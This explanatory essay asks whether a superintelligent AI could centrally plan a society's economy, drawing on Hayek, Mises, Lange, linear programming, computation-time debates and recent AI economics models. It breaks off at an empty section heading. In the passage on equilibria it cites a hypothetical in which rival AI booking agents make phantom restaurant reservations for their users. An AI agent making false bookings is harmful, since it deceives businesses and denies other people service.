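# Could a superintelligent ruler manage a society of independent agents? The limits of knowledge and power

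## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Economists have argued for about a century over whether one authority could direct a whole economy as well as markets do. Political philosophers have argued for far longer over whether a wise ruler would govern better than the people themselves. Both arguments now extend to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some people believe such an AI could run a society better than markets and elected governments. Others believe no ruler could, however intelligent, because a society consists of agents. An agent is a person, organisation or AI system that has its own aims, chooses its own actions and responds to what others do. A ruler is any single authority, human or AI, that can set both the rules of a society and its outcomes. A ruler acts as a planner when it decides what to produce, how and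 for whom.

### What a ruler would need

Suppose a city of a million people puts an AI in charge. The AI decides what the city produces, where everyone works and who wins when neighbours quarrel. On its first day, it has to decide how many loaves the bakeries should bake, whether to train forty more nurses or forty more bus drivers, and whether a joiner with a workshop under someone's bedroom may use his saw at night.

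To do any of this, the AI needs a goal that defines what it means for the city to do well, precisely enough to rank one choice against another. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Friedrich Hayek (1944) gave examples of the choices a planner faces: higher wages for nurses or more services for the sick, more milk for children or better pay for farm workers. He thought a general wish to be fair would settle none of them, and that the planner would need a complete scale of values on which every want of every person has its place.

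The AI also needs facts, such as how much flour the bakeries have, which bus has a failing gearbox, and which nurse is about to move away. It needs to predict how people will respond, because acting on the facts changes them. If it warns that bread will run short next month, people fill their freezers and cause a shortage this week. It also needs a way to get its decisions carried out. Bakers have to bake, drivers have to turn up, and the joiner has to stop sawing even when no inspector is listening.

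A ruler can have some of these and lack the others. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. According to Acemoglu, Stalin had all the information he needed and used it to take as much grain out of the region as possible. More information would not have helped the Ukrainians, because the problem was Stalin's goals.

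The textbook version of the planner's problem covers less than this. In this version, which Hayek (1945) described and rejected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, if we have all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem is "purely one of logic". Hayek objected that no single mind ever has all that information. This version also treats labour as a resource, like coal, and leaves out whether the people who supply it will do what the solution requires of them.

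### Three rulers that the debate runs together

People who disagree about whether a superintelligence could run the city often have different machines in mind. The least powerful is a fast ruler, which computes at enormous speed but knows only what people and instruments report to it. An observing ruler computes as fast and also sees nearly everything, including each stockroom and bank balance and perhaps each conversation. A controlling ruler has both of those powers and can also determine what people do, or even what they want.

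An objection that defeats one of these rulers may not affect another. Valentin Boboc points out in *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?* that in an economy without money, 10 goods can trade against one another in 45 pairs, and a million goods in close to 500 billion. That many calculations would be a problem for slow computers, but the fast ruler can do them by definition. A more serious objection is that nobody told the AI about the grinding gearbox. This defeats the fast ruler however quickly it computes, but not the observing ruler, which has already detected the noise. Hoarding may trouble even the observing ruler. It knows what is in every freezer today, but it must still work out what a million people will do once they learn of its plan. The controlling ruler stops people from hoarding, or from wanting to.

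*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models two separate ways that AI changes who makes decisions. AI can increase the capacity to process information, and it can convert what people on the spot know into data that a headquarters can own. Greater processing capacity does not guarantee that more of this local knowledge will be converted into data.

An AI ruler that determines what people want avoids the practical objections, but its subjects no longer have aims of their own, so the city is no longer a society of independent agents. Someone may still think it a good city, but the question is then whether anyone should want such rule, rather than whether it would work. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026), which restates the economics of Hayek and his teacher's generation as axioms and theorems, excludes such a being because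 the old arguments concerned human policymakers and a deity is outside their scope.

The word "superintelligence" describes skill in thinking, so on its own it gives us only the fast ruler, not a deity. Such a ruler would still have to acquire sensors, access to records and the power to compel others. A very intelligent system might be good at acquiring these, but that claim needs its own argument.

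### Setting rules and fixing outcomes

The city could ask its AI to set general rules within which people choose for themselves, such as a ban on running power tools after ten at night or a rule that a contract binds whoever signs it. Or it could ask the AI to decide particular outcomes, such as that one joiner moves to a certain workshop on Tuesday and makes sixty chairs. In 1944, Hayek compared the first job to writing the Highway Code and the second to telling each driver where to go.

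Deciding outcomes takes far more knowledge than setting general rules. The people who write a highway code need not know who will drive where, or why. A planner who decides how many pigs to raise or how many buses to run cannot rely on a fixed principle, because the right number depends on current circumstances. Hayek thought that the more the state planned this way, the harder planning became for everyone else. People can make plans only if they can foresee what the state will do, and case-by-case decisions are hard to foresee.

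The distinction between rules and orders is less secure under a superintelligence than under a parliament. Hayek held that lawmakers can be impartial only because they do not know whom a general rule will help. If the AI knows that the ten o'clock rule will ruin this joiner and enrich that furniture factory, it chooses between them when it chooses the rule. Hayek drew the same conclusion about any state that knows the precise effects of its measures. He also said that such a state leaves people no choice, which seems too strong. Even if the AI foresees what the joiner will do, he still makes the decision himself, and under a rule he may work mornings, rent a shed elsewhere or change his trade, none of which an order would allow.

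### Five terms from economics

A *market price* is the rate at which people exchange a good for money. Hayek's example, from 1945, is tin. If a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers can respond to the higher price by using less tin or switching to a substitute, without knowing what caused the increase. Demand for the substitute then rises, and the adjustment spreads to substitutes for the substitute and to everything made from any of them. Tens of thousands of people use less tin without being ordered to, and perhaps only a handful of them know why it became scarcer.

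An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) imagined a state that gives everyone ration coupons. A beer drinker gets coupons for soft drinks he does not care for, and a teetotaller gets coupons for beer. They swap and both gain, so the original distribution was not Pareto efficient. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on the blog Streetwise Professor, points out that an economy has many Pareto efficient allocations, and that they treat people very differently. Even a city in which one family owns everything can be Pareto efficient, since giving anything to the others would make the family worse off.

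An *externality* is an effect of someone's action on others for which that person neither pays nor is paid. Mises gives an example, though he did not use the word. A man calculating whether a waterworks will be profitable counts everything that has a price. He cannot count the beauty of the waterfall that the works would spoil, except to the extent that fewer tourists would come. The people who loved the view bear a loss that appears in nobody's accounts. Mises thought this limit of calculating in money was tolerable, because people can weigh beauty directly once they see that it is at stake.

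In an *equilibrium*, nobody gains by changing what they do while everyone else carries on as before. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and it hardly matters which a country has as long as all its drivers do the same. In a market, the equilibrium price is the one at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Equilibria can also be bad. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco on which rival AI booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people cannot dine, although each system has done its job perfectly. If no system can gain by giving up phantom bookings while its rivals keep making them, this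 situation is an equilibrium, and making any one system more intelligent will not end it.

An *objective function* is a rule that scores every possible outcome so that a planner can look for the best one. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), the Polish economist Oskar Lange suggested scoring outcomes by the increase in national income over a certain period. Suppose the city's AI compares two plans. The first adds 100 million to the city's income but nothing to the income of its poorest tenth. The second adds 60 million, half of which goes to the poorest tenth. With the same facts and the same computer, the AI would choose the first plan under Lange's rule and the second under a rule that scores only the income of the poorest tenth.

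### How the debate began and why it reopened

The modern debate started in 1920, when Mises asked how a socialist state would decide whether to build a railway. Its officials could list the labour, iron and coal the line would consume and the transport it would save. But if the state owned all the means of production, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices, and the officials would have no common unit for comparing the costs with the savings. This is called the calculation problem. Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error. In 1945, Hayek shifted the argument from arithmetic to information. He argued that the facts needed to direct an economy are scattered among people and never available to one mind, which economists call the knowledge problem.

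One premise of Mises's case against planning was that the mind of one man, however cunning, is too weak to grasp the importance of all the countless goods used in production. Hayek, also a critic of planning, granted in an aside that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the solution that prices bring about. A superintelligence puts Mises's premise in doubt, and people now propose to build the kind of mind Hayek imagined. In 1967 Lange wrote that a computer would solve the planner's equations in less than a second, though he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer. Emanuele Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, traces the debate's revival to the lack of a conclusive argument from either Mises or Hayek that planning is impossible in principle. AI may also change how organisations are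 structured. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the deep hierarchies of human organisations to how little information people can pass to one another, and suggests that large groups of AI systems might gather information and plan more centrally.

Mises also made an argument against central planning that did not depend on the planner's limited intelligence. He held that prices for machines and materials arise only when different owners trade them, and a more intelligent planner would not supply those owners. Anyone who argues that superintelligence overcomes Mises's objection has to show that it can plan without those prices or compute a substitute for them.

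The best-known recent advocate of planning is Martin Sandbu of the *Financial Times*. According to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), he holds that AI makes a socialist economy possible in this century. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, had already predicted that abundant data would let planners find the market's invisible hand. The blog Conversable Economist presents Ma's prediction alongside a 2023 reply by the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who think Ma repeats Lange's mistake of treating a problem of knowledge as one of computation. Boboc and the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* agree with them, arguing that markets create much of the information a planner would have to collect.

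Several positions fit neither camp. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make central control more efficient, chiefly inside firms, and warn that political power may become concentrated along with economic power. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute would keep competition but have AI intermediaries pay suppliers for the benefit they deliver. Acemoglu doubts that AI could do everything the market does, and would oppose a central planner even if AI could, because of the power the planner would hold. Trivedi and colleagues, who are AI researchers, object to picturing one powerful optimiser acting on a static world, because the people and machines around it adapt to what it does. Defenders of democracy can accept that a ruler would choose wisely and still deny it the right to choose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with one highest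 decision-maker that no rival can overturn, appeals mainly as a way to avoid conflict between rival powers. That danger would remain even if Hayek were right that prices coordinate the use of goods such as tin better than a planner could.

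## The case that an economy can be planned by calculation

Lange answered Mises in 1936 with a scheme for planning by trial and error. Households choose what to buy and where to work, while the state owns the factories and a planning board sets a price for every machine and material. Factory managers have to treat those prices as fixed. They use the cheapest method available and expand until one more unit would cost more to make than it sells for. If they ask for more steel than the mills supply, the board raises the price of steel, and if steel piles up, the board lowers it. Lange thought markets also found their prices by trial and error, so he saw no reason a board should do worse.

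This scheme assumed that the adjustments would settle down. In 1967 he turned instead to a computer, which would solve the planner's equations without them, and he thought it made the market look old-fashioned. But someone would have to put every factory's costs into those equations, whereas under the earlier scheme a manager could keep his cost figures in his head, because the board learned what it needed from his orders.

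### Prices without trade

In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich came up with linear programming while planning production for the plywood industry, according to the think tank C4SS. Linear programming finds the plan that scores highest on an objective function when resources are limited and everything scales in proportion, so that twice as many chairs take twice as much wood.

Suppose the city's furniture factory has 100 hours of labour and 70 sheets of plywood. A chair takes one hour and one sheet and scores 3 points. A table takes two hours and one sheet and scores 5. If the factory makes only chairs, it runs out of plywood at 70 chairs and scores 210. If it makes only tables, it runs out of labour at 50 tables and scores 250. The best plan is 40 chairs and 30 tables, which uses up both resources and scores 270.

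With one more hour of labour, the best plan becomes 39 chairs and 31 tables, for 272 points. With one more sheet of plywood instead, it becomes 42 chairs and 29 tables, for 271. Economists call these gains *shadow prices*. An hour is worth 2 points and a sheet is worth 1. Suppose a foreman suggests making stools, which take half an hour and one sheet each. Those resources are worth 2 points elsewhere, so a stool is worth making only if it scores more than 2. The foreman can work this out from the two shadow prices without seeing the rest of the plan.

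This is the planners' best reply to Mises. Nobody traded the plywood, yet it has a price that reflects what else the factory could have made from it. A planner can also price things that markets often leave out. If the plan limits smoke from the city's factories, the shadow price of that limit measures how much output the city gives up for cleaner air.

But the prices depend on the points, and someone had to decide that a table scores 5. Kantorovich sometimes avoided assigning points by fixing the proportions of the output, such as three nappies to every towel, and then maximizing the number of these bundles. The statistician Cosma Shalizi replies in his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that the planners then have to choose the proportions.

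### Making the parts of a plan fit

A planner also has to make the parts of a plan fit together. Power stations use metal goods, and metalworks use electricity, so a city that wants more of either needs more of both. The economist Wassily Leontief described this with the equation

x = Ax + d, where A = [0.2, 0.3; 0.4, 0.1] and d = (60, 30).

Here d is what households want, 60 units of electricity and 30 of metal goods, and x is the total that the city has to produce. Each column of A is a recipe. Making a unit of electricity uses up 0.2 units of electricity and 0.4 of metal goods, and making a unit of metal goods uses up 0.3 units of electricity and 0.1 of metal goods. The answer is x = (105, 80). To check it, add up the uses of each good:

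- Electricity: 0.2 × 105 + 0.3 × 80 + 60 = 21 + 24 + 60 = 105
- Metal goods: 0.4 × 105 + 0.1 × 80 + 30 = 42 + 8 + 30 = 80

A computer can find this answer by repeated correction. It starts by planning only what households want, (60, 30). Producing that much uses 21 units of electricity and 27 of metal goods, so the computer raises the plan to (81, 57). The larger plan uses more inputs, so the computer raises it again, to (93.3, 68.1), then to about (99.1, 74.1) and (102.1, 77.0). The error roughly halves each time, and after ten rounds both figures are within 0.05 of the right answer.

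The same procedure works for millions of goods because most goods use few others directly. A table of recipes for a million goods has a trillion cells, but nearly all of them are zero, since a loaf needs flour and yeast but not ball bearings, and the computer can skip the zeros. If each good uses 100 others, a round takes 100 million multiplications, and a laptop can do fifty rounds in seconds. *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012) gives the computing time as proportional to kn log(1/ε), where n is the number of goods, k is the average number of inputs per good and ε is the error the planner will accept.

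In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) found it trivial to plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on ordinary hardware. His planner would recalculate every night from what factories and citizens report. It also doesn't assume that the inputs needed per unit of output stay the same at every scale. A dairy manager, for example, reports how much milk it takes to make one, two and three pounds of cheese, and the computer fits a curve. Samothrakis wants to plan only the necessities of life this way, and he assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating.

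In 1993, Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell used Leontief's equation to design a whole socialist economy. They plan in physical units and value goods by the hours of work needed to make them. Suppose a unit of electricity takes 1.6 hours at the power station and a unit of metal goods takes 0.9 hours at the metalworks. Adding the hours that went into the inputs, and into the inputs' inputs, brings the totals to 3 hours for electricity and 2 for metal goods. People earn a certificate for each hour they work and spend it in shops, which adjust prices until the goods just sell out. The planner makes more metal goods if they sell for 3 certificates, which is more than the 2 hours they took to make, and fewer if they sell for 1. In an article the same year, which Econlib quotes, Cockshott and Cottrell argued that computers had become good enough to make effective planning possible.

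Shalizi agreed with Cockshott that a computer can quickly add up the inputs a plan requires, but objected that someone must first decide what to make and choose one way of making each thing. Steelmakers can use more labour and less electricity, or the reverse, and the better choice depends on how scarce each is. A method that saves an hour of work may use up the last of the city's clean water, which a count of labour hours doesn't include. To choose between methods, the planner has to solve Kantorovich's problem, which takes much longer.

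### How long the computing would take

The most extreme estimate comes from Engelhardt (2013), in *Central Planning's Computation Problem*. He imagined a computer that shares out 80,000 kinds of consumer goods among six billion people to maximise their total satisfaction. He assumed it knew everyone's tastes perfectly, and he left out production. The computer would have to solve about 480 trillion equations, because there is an unknown for every pairing of a person and a good. Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, working together, would need 10.5 quintillion years. Boboc repeated the figure in his reply to the *Financial Times*.

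Nearly all of that time comes from Engelhardt's choice of method. He assumed Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time and takes a thousand times as long when the number of equations grows tenfold. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, pointed out that this method does not fit the problem, because it cannot rule out giving someone a negative quantity of a good. He proposed starting with equal shares and repeatedly moving each good from the people who would gain least from a little more of it to the people who would gain most. With 10,000 people and 10,000 goods, this took his desktop computer about a minute. He estimated that a supercomputer could solve Engelhardt's full problem in about five minutes.

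In *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) accepted the criticism of the method but objected that Cottrell had treated each good separately, even though a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. When they let every good affect the value of every other, the original problem still took only about eight minutes on the supercomputers of 2013. They then raised the number of goods to 373 million, roughly the number Amazon sells, and reported that the calculation would take 108,529 years on a machine that performs a quintillion operations a second.

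That figure looks like an arithmetic error. The formula behind the eight-minute estimate gives about 108.5 years for the larger problem, and the printed figure would be right for a machine a thousand times slower. Even the corrected figure assumes that every product on Amazon changes the value of every other product to every person on earth. If each product affected only a hundred others, the same formula would give about 15 minutes.

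According to Cottrell, no serious socialist has proposed that planners maximise total satisfaction. Planned economies left consumer goods to some kind of market, and ordinary markets do not maximise total satisfaction either.

Shalizi poses a better test, because he starts from the problem that Kantorovich wanted to solve. Under the best general guarantee he knew of in 2012, computing time grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities the planner has to choose. A thousand times as many quantities would take about 30 billion times as long. Good software on a desktop could handle 12 or 13 million quantities in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously called one second. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, but a planner also has to count the same product in different places separately, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow.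 If the plan distinguishes a thousand locations, it has 12 billion quantities, and the one second becomes about a thousand years.

Lange's first scheme does not avoid the difficulty, since as far as anyone knew, computing the best prices was as hard as computing the best plan. A planner also cannot simply break the economy into small independent problems, because nearly everything needs labour, and labour is limited. If the planner ignores such links, the computer working on each problem runs something very like a firm, and the mismatches between these computers closely resemble those of a market.

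Faster hardware or a better algorithm could shorten the thousand years. A supercomputer that performs a quintillion operations a second is at least ten million times as fast as a desktop of 2012. If this problem could use all that speed, the thousand years would shrink to about an hour. But such machines get their speed from tens of thousands of processors working at once, and Shalizi says that linear programs divide well among processors only when they have a special structure, which he sees no reason to expect in an economy. With an algorithm whose running time grew only as n², the one second would become 12 days, and if the time grew in proportion to n, 17 minutes. Shalizi knew of no such algorithm and saw no good reason to think one existed. A superintelligence might find one, but planners cannot count on that.

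### Problems that are hard for markets too

Linear programming assumes that everything scales smoothly, but much of an economy does not. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel, a crew and a runway even if the plane is nearly empty, so a planner cannot always improve a plan by halving everything in it. Mathematicians call such a problem *non-convex*, meaning that a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable. Shalizi notes that no general method solves large problems of this kind quickly.

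The standard proof that competitive markets are efficient also fails when there are fixed costs like these. An airline that already flies the route can undercut a newcomer, so one airline may end up with a monopoly, possibly because it started first.

Even when production scales smoothly, the prices at which every market clears still have to be computed. Fast methods exist for some cases, such as when a person's total satisfaction is the sum of the satisfaction they get from each good. But theorists have shown that when goods are useful only in fixed combinations, the general problem is at least as hard as finding equilibria in two-player games, for which researchers have long sought a fast method without finding one.

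This limits markets as much as planners. Haggling is also a procedure, so if no fast procedure can find the equilibrium, buyers and sellers cannot find it quickly either, and they trade at somewhat wrong prices. A critic who compares a real planner with a market in perfect equilibrium is therefore using a market that may not exist as the standard.

Markets do have one computing advantage. Shalizi cites work by Robert Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs approach an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only as n² log(1/ε), faster than any centralised method Shalizi knew of. But which equilibrium they approach depends on who happens to trade with whom. The participants also have to spend their own time on the computing. In the note *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, Shalizi wonders whether markets replace one planner's impossible calculation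 with an unbearable burden on everyone who has to follow all the prices.

The benefit of accepting an approximate answer depends on the problem. In the example with electricity and metal goods, accepting twice the error saves only one round. In linear programming, accepting an error of one part in a hundred instead of one in a million saves only about two-thirds of the work. With non-convex problems, an approximate answer may be the only one available in time.

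Electricity grids are already planned by calculation. In much of the United States, companies submit offers to supply power, and a central computer selects which stations should run, in some places for each five-minute period of the day. Streetwise Professor, a fierce critic of central planning, says that these systems resemble Lange's scheme in crucial ways. Because a power station is either on or off, the scheduling problem is non-convex and hard to solve exactly, so operators accept a schedule close to the best one. The computer still depends on the companies' offers, and it plans only one industry.

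A national planner could similarly start from what the economy produced yesterday, look for changes that would improve the score, and stop when it ran out of time. This would not be guaranteed to find the best plan, but a market is not guaranteed to reach the best outcome either once there are fixed costs.

*The Incompleteness of Central Planning* draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no computer, however fast, could plan an economy, even with all the data. It is hard to see how this could rule out an ordinary plan. If a plan lists whole numbers of a fixed set of goods, limited resources allow only finitely many plans, and a computer could in principle score each one. That might take longer than the age of the universe, but then the problem is, as Shalizi puts it, "about scale, not principle".

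### Planning in practice

Large companies already plan. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued that Walmart and Amazon direct resources on the scale of whole countries without using markets internally, which they took as evidence that a planned economy could work. *Planned Economy and Economic Planning* summarises and disputes this argument. The comparison shows that planning can work on a very large scale, but Walmart buys its goods at market prices and can judge a plan by its profit. Shalizi points out that the planners of a whole economy cannot use profit this way, because they set the prices used to calculate it.

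The Soviet Union considered a national computer network for planning but never built it in full. In the early 1960s, the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed connecting factories and ministries to a computing centre in Moscow through regional centres, so that planners could work from current figures. An early version would also have replaced cash with electronic payments. Ministries fought over who would control the network, the leadership declined to fund all of it, and the country ended up with separate systems that mostly could not exchange data. In *Red Plenty*, the Francis Spufford novel that prompted Shalizi's essay, an economist calculates that the best computer of the day would need a hundred million years to run Glushkov's scheme.

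Chile got further in the early 1970s, when its socialist government invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help design a system called Cybersyn. According to FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), factories would send production data to a central network, and officials would monitor the economy from an operations room. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, the government used Cybersyn's telex machines to keep supplies moving. Samothrakis considers Cybersyn the closest any partly automated planning system has come to operating. The new regime dismantled it after Augusto Pinochet's coup in 1973. Cybersyn mainly helped officials notice problems and respond to them, so even if it had run longer, we would have learned little about whether a computer could calculate a whole plan.

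### What AI adds

Sandbu's August 2026 article in the *Financial Times* brought the argument to a wide audience. In the extract INDEP published, he says that AI might make planning realistic even if it fulfils only part of its promise. He goes further than Lange, who assumed that someone would supply the equations. In a passage quoted by Streetwise Professor, Sandbu thinks AI could collect vast numbers of prices and eventually do without them by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost".

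His critics mostly attack this claim about data. Streetwise Professor replies that if AI allocates everything, there will be no transactions for it to collect prices from. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), from the Dutch pension company APG, grants that AI might work out how many trousers and shoes people need today and who could make them most efficiently. But it doubts that AI could know in advance which new products will succeed, and gives the example of the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006. Of these replies, only Boboc's relies on computing time, and he uses the estimate that Cottrell had corrected five years earlier.

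Edward Parson had already asked what would remain of the debate if computing were no obstacle. In *Max* (2020), he imagines an AI of that name with no binding limits on its computing power and compares three ways it might run an economy. In the first, Max tells each enterprise what to produce. Parson thinks this would fail for much the same reason as earlier planning, because managers would still have their own interests, which faster computers would not change. In the second, Max sets prices, as Lange proposed, which need not have the same problem.

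Even if Max had unlimited computing power, Parson would prefer a third arrangement, in which people trade freely and the AI adds a tax or subsidy to each market price. If a loaf sells for 2.00 and the bakery's vans do 0.10 worth of harm to the neighbours' lungs, Max adds 0.10 to the price. It could do the same for every externality in the economy and also restrain monopolies. Parson calls this version "Pigovian Max", after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed such taxes. Max would still need data, room for new products and a definition of social welfare.

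Given accurate data and an agreed goal, a planner with fast computers can already check whether a plan for millions of goods is consistent. It can also price machines and materials that nobody trades, which Mises thought impossible. It cannot guarantee the best plan for a whole economy in full detail, but it could offer one that improves on what people have now. Any argument that such a planner would still fail has to be about where the data and the goal come from, or whether people would carry out the plan.

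## The case that AI can bring local knowledge to the centre

A planner can use only the facts that reach it. A bus driver who hears the gearbox grinding has information that the city's AI lacks, and Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to people like the driver. In slides for a September 2025 workshop, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig described the general principle as putting knowledge and decisions in the same place. A bus company can do that by letting the driver decide when the bus needs repair, or by fitting a microphone to the gearbox and letting headquarters decide. Hayek thought the second way was usually impossible, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is making it possible, and they modelled when it would also be more efficient.

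### Why it matters who owns the ovens

The model has a headquarters and two local managers. One example is a chain of cafés. At the start, the three parties decide whether the managers or headquarters will own the ovens. Each then decides how much effort to put into the business. A manager might spend her evenings learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can require this, because nobody can list in advance what there will be to learn. The three divide the earnings only after they have put in the effort.

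Each party's share depends partly on what it could earn without the others. A manager who owns her ovens can carry on alone if the talks fail, so she keeps some of the benefit of knowing the neighbourhood. If headquarters owns the ovens, she expects to leave with nothing if they fail, so she makes less effort. But a headquarters that owns both sets of ovens can run them together, which may make her effort worth more.

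Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe this trade-off with two numbers. λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés' equipment instead of only hers. α is the fraction of the value of her effort that she could get without headquarters. They divide the earnings by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

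Suppose that with headquarters' help and only her own ovens, an extra hour of a manager's effort would produce €6, and that α is 0.2, so that alone she would produce €1.20. There are six orders in which the three can join. In three of them she arrives before headquarters, in one she joins headquarters while the other manager is absent, and in two she arrives last. If she owns her ovens, she gets half of €1.20 and a sixth of €6, which comes to €1.60. If headquarters owns everything, she gets nothing for working alone, but the €6 becomes 6λ, and a sixth of that is λ euros. The orders in which she arrives last pay her the same either way. So central ownership gives her more reason to work if λ is above 1.6. For any α, the condition is

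λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the ovens, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. The condition isn't necessary, because central ownership can also produce more with a smaller λ if headquarters' effort matters enough.

The result changes if the manager cannot transfer her knowledge to anyone else and her ovens are useless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the other café's ovens while the other manager is absent, so λ no longer affects the comparison. In the example, the manager gets €1.00 for her extra hour under central ownership and €1.60 under local ownership, while headquarters' incentives are the same in both cases. Local ownership is therefore better, however large the gains from coordination. This is Hayek's conclusion, derived from the assumption that local knowledge cannot be transferred.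 If AI makes that assumption false, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, and the first condition applies again.

### A headquarters with limited attention

Even a headquarters that has all the knowledge may be unable to think about all of it. In the third version of the model there are N managers, and headquarters can process the affairs of only K of them. Central ownership is then sure to win if

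λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.41 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, and about 1.20 if it can handle all 100. Greater processing power makes central ownership easier to justify.

That direction is plausible, but the formula seems to be wrong for large chains. When a manager joins a group that already contains headquarters and forty other managers, her effort is worth only as much under the formula as if hers were the only café in the group. But the other managers would bring their ovens to the group even if they owned the ovens themselves, and headquarters could coordinate all the cafés without owning any. This problem cannot arise with two managers. Extending the two-manager calculation to N managers, with a headquarters that can handle them all, gives a threshold of 1 + αN(N + 1)/2. For 100 cafés, that is 1,011, not 1.20. Central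 ownership could still be better below this threshold because of what headquarters contributes, but not because of the managers' incentives.

The model is also about firms. Its managers agree to the arrangement at the start, and nothing in it represents an authority that owns every café, farm and flour mill. Avi Goldfarb, a University of Toronto economist who discussed the paper, writes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that he has doubts about using the model to draw conclusions about Hayek and socialism, but he leaves that judgement to specialists.

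### How AI could make knowledge transferable

The model shows what follows if headquarters can acquire local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give three kinds of example to support the separate claim that AI lets it do so. AI can read old archives and operating records that nobody had time to search. It can learn skills from recordings of people using them. And it can find patterns that no person knew, such as signs of fraud among millions of payments.

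The skills matter most here, because they include tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that studying the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. As the Cosmos Institute acknowledges, cars now drive themselves very well. Computers learned from recordings of driving, without drivers having to explain what they knew, and a company can copy the result into every car it makes. So a machine may be able to acquire knowledge that people cannot state.

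Some of Hayek's examples of local knowledge also look easier to centralise than they did in 1945. He mentioned people who know about half-empty freight journeys, or spare stock that could fill a gap in supplies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that Walmart can now see such things in its sales data, sometimes better than a local shopkeeper could. Zou defends Hayek in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, but grants that AI substantially strengthens the case for certain forms of planning.

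In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu called the idea of "AI socialism" only a superficial critique of Hayek. Hayek had written that some knowledge by its nature cannot enter into statistics, and Acemoglu took this to mean that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. But Hayek objected to statistics because they lump together things that differ in place or quality, and an AI does not have to work from totals. It can keep a separate record of every lorry, with its route and free space. Acemoglu's other point is harder to answer. He reads Hayek as concerned mainly with how an economy adapts to change, which requires people to produce new information as well as someone to collect what already exists.

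At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, agrees with Hayek. The blogger DBx (2026) quotes a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report in which the company describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, and expects a centralised intelligence to have the same trouble as earlier planners. Sensors and fast networks deal fairly well with knowledge that is only fleeting or local, but they help less with knowledge that has left no trace outside somebody's head.

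### Processing what arrives

Giving headquarters more knowledge helps only if headquarters can process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that people's conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second, which is a few letters of text. The AI models they describe, from 2025 and earlier, could take in up to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up further facts in large databases. A centre also reduces the number of communication channels needed. If 100 cafés all message one another directly, they need 9,900 one-way channels, whereas each needs only one connection to a headquarters.

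Markets also reduce the need for communication. In 2023, Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether Hayek would accept central planning if planners' computers improved greatly. In reply, Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) drew on a result from economic theory that no arrangement that reaches an efficient outcome uses less information than a competitive market. Hayek's tin users, for instance, needed to know only the price. But this advantage shrinks as communication becomes easier. A planner that needed a thousand times as much data as a market might still manage if the data were easy enough to send.

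AI can also bring central knowledge to local managers. Goldfarb points out that a franchise's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the company manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI gave the manager of one restaurant the forecasting and stock control of a large chain, she might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think that where cafés or factories depend heavily on one another, the need to coordinate them will still favour central control.

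Goldfarb's outcome depends on who has access to the AI. He expects it to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, and notes that 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. His argument is much weaker if one ruler has a much better AI than anyone else.

### Mrs. Fields and Walmart

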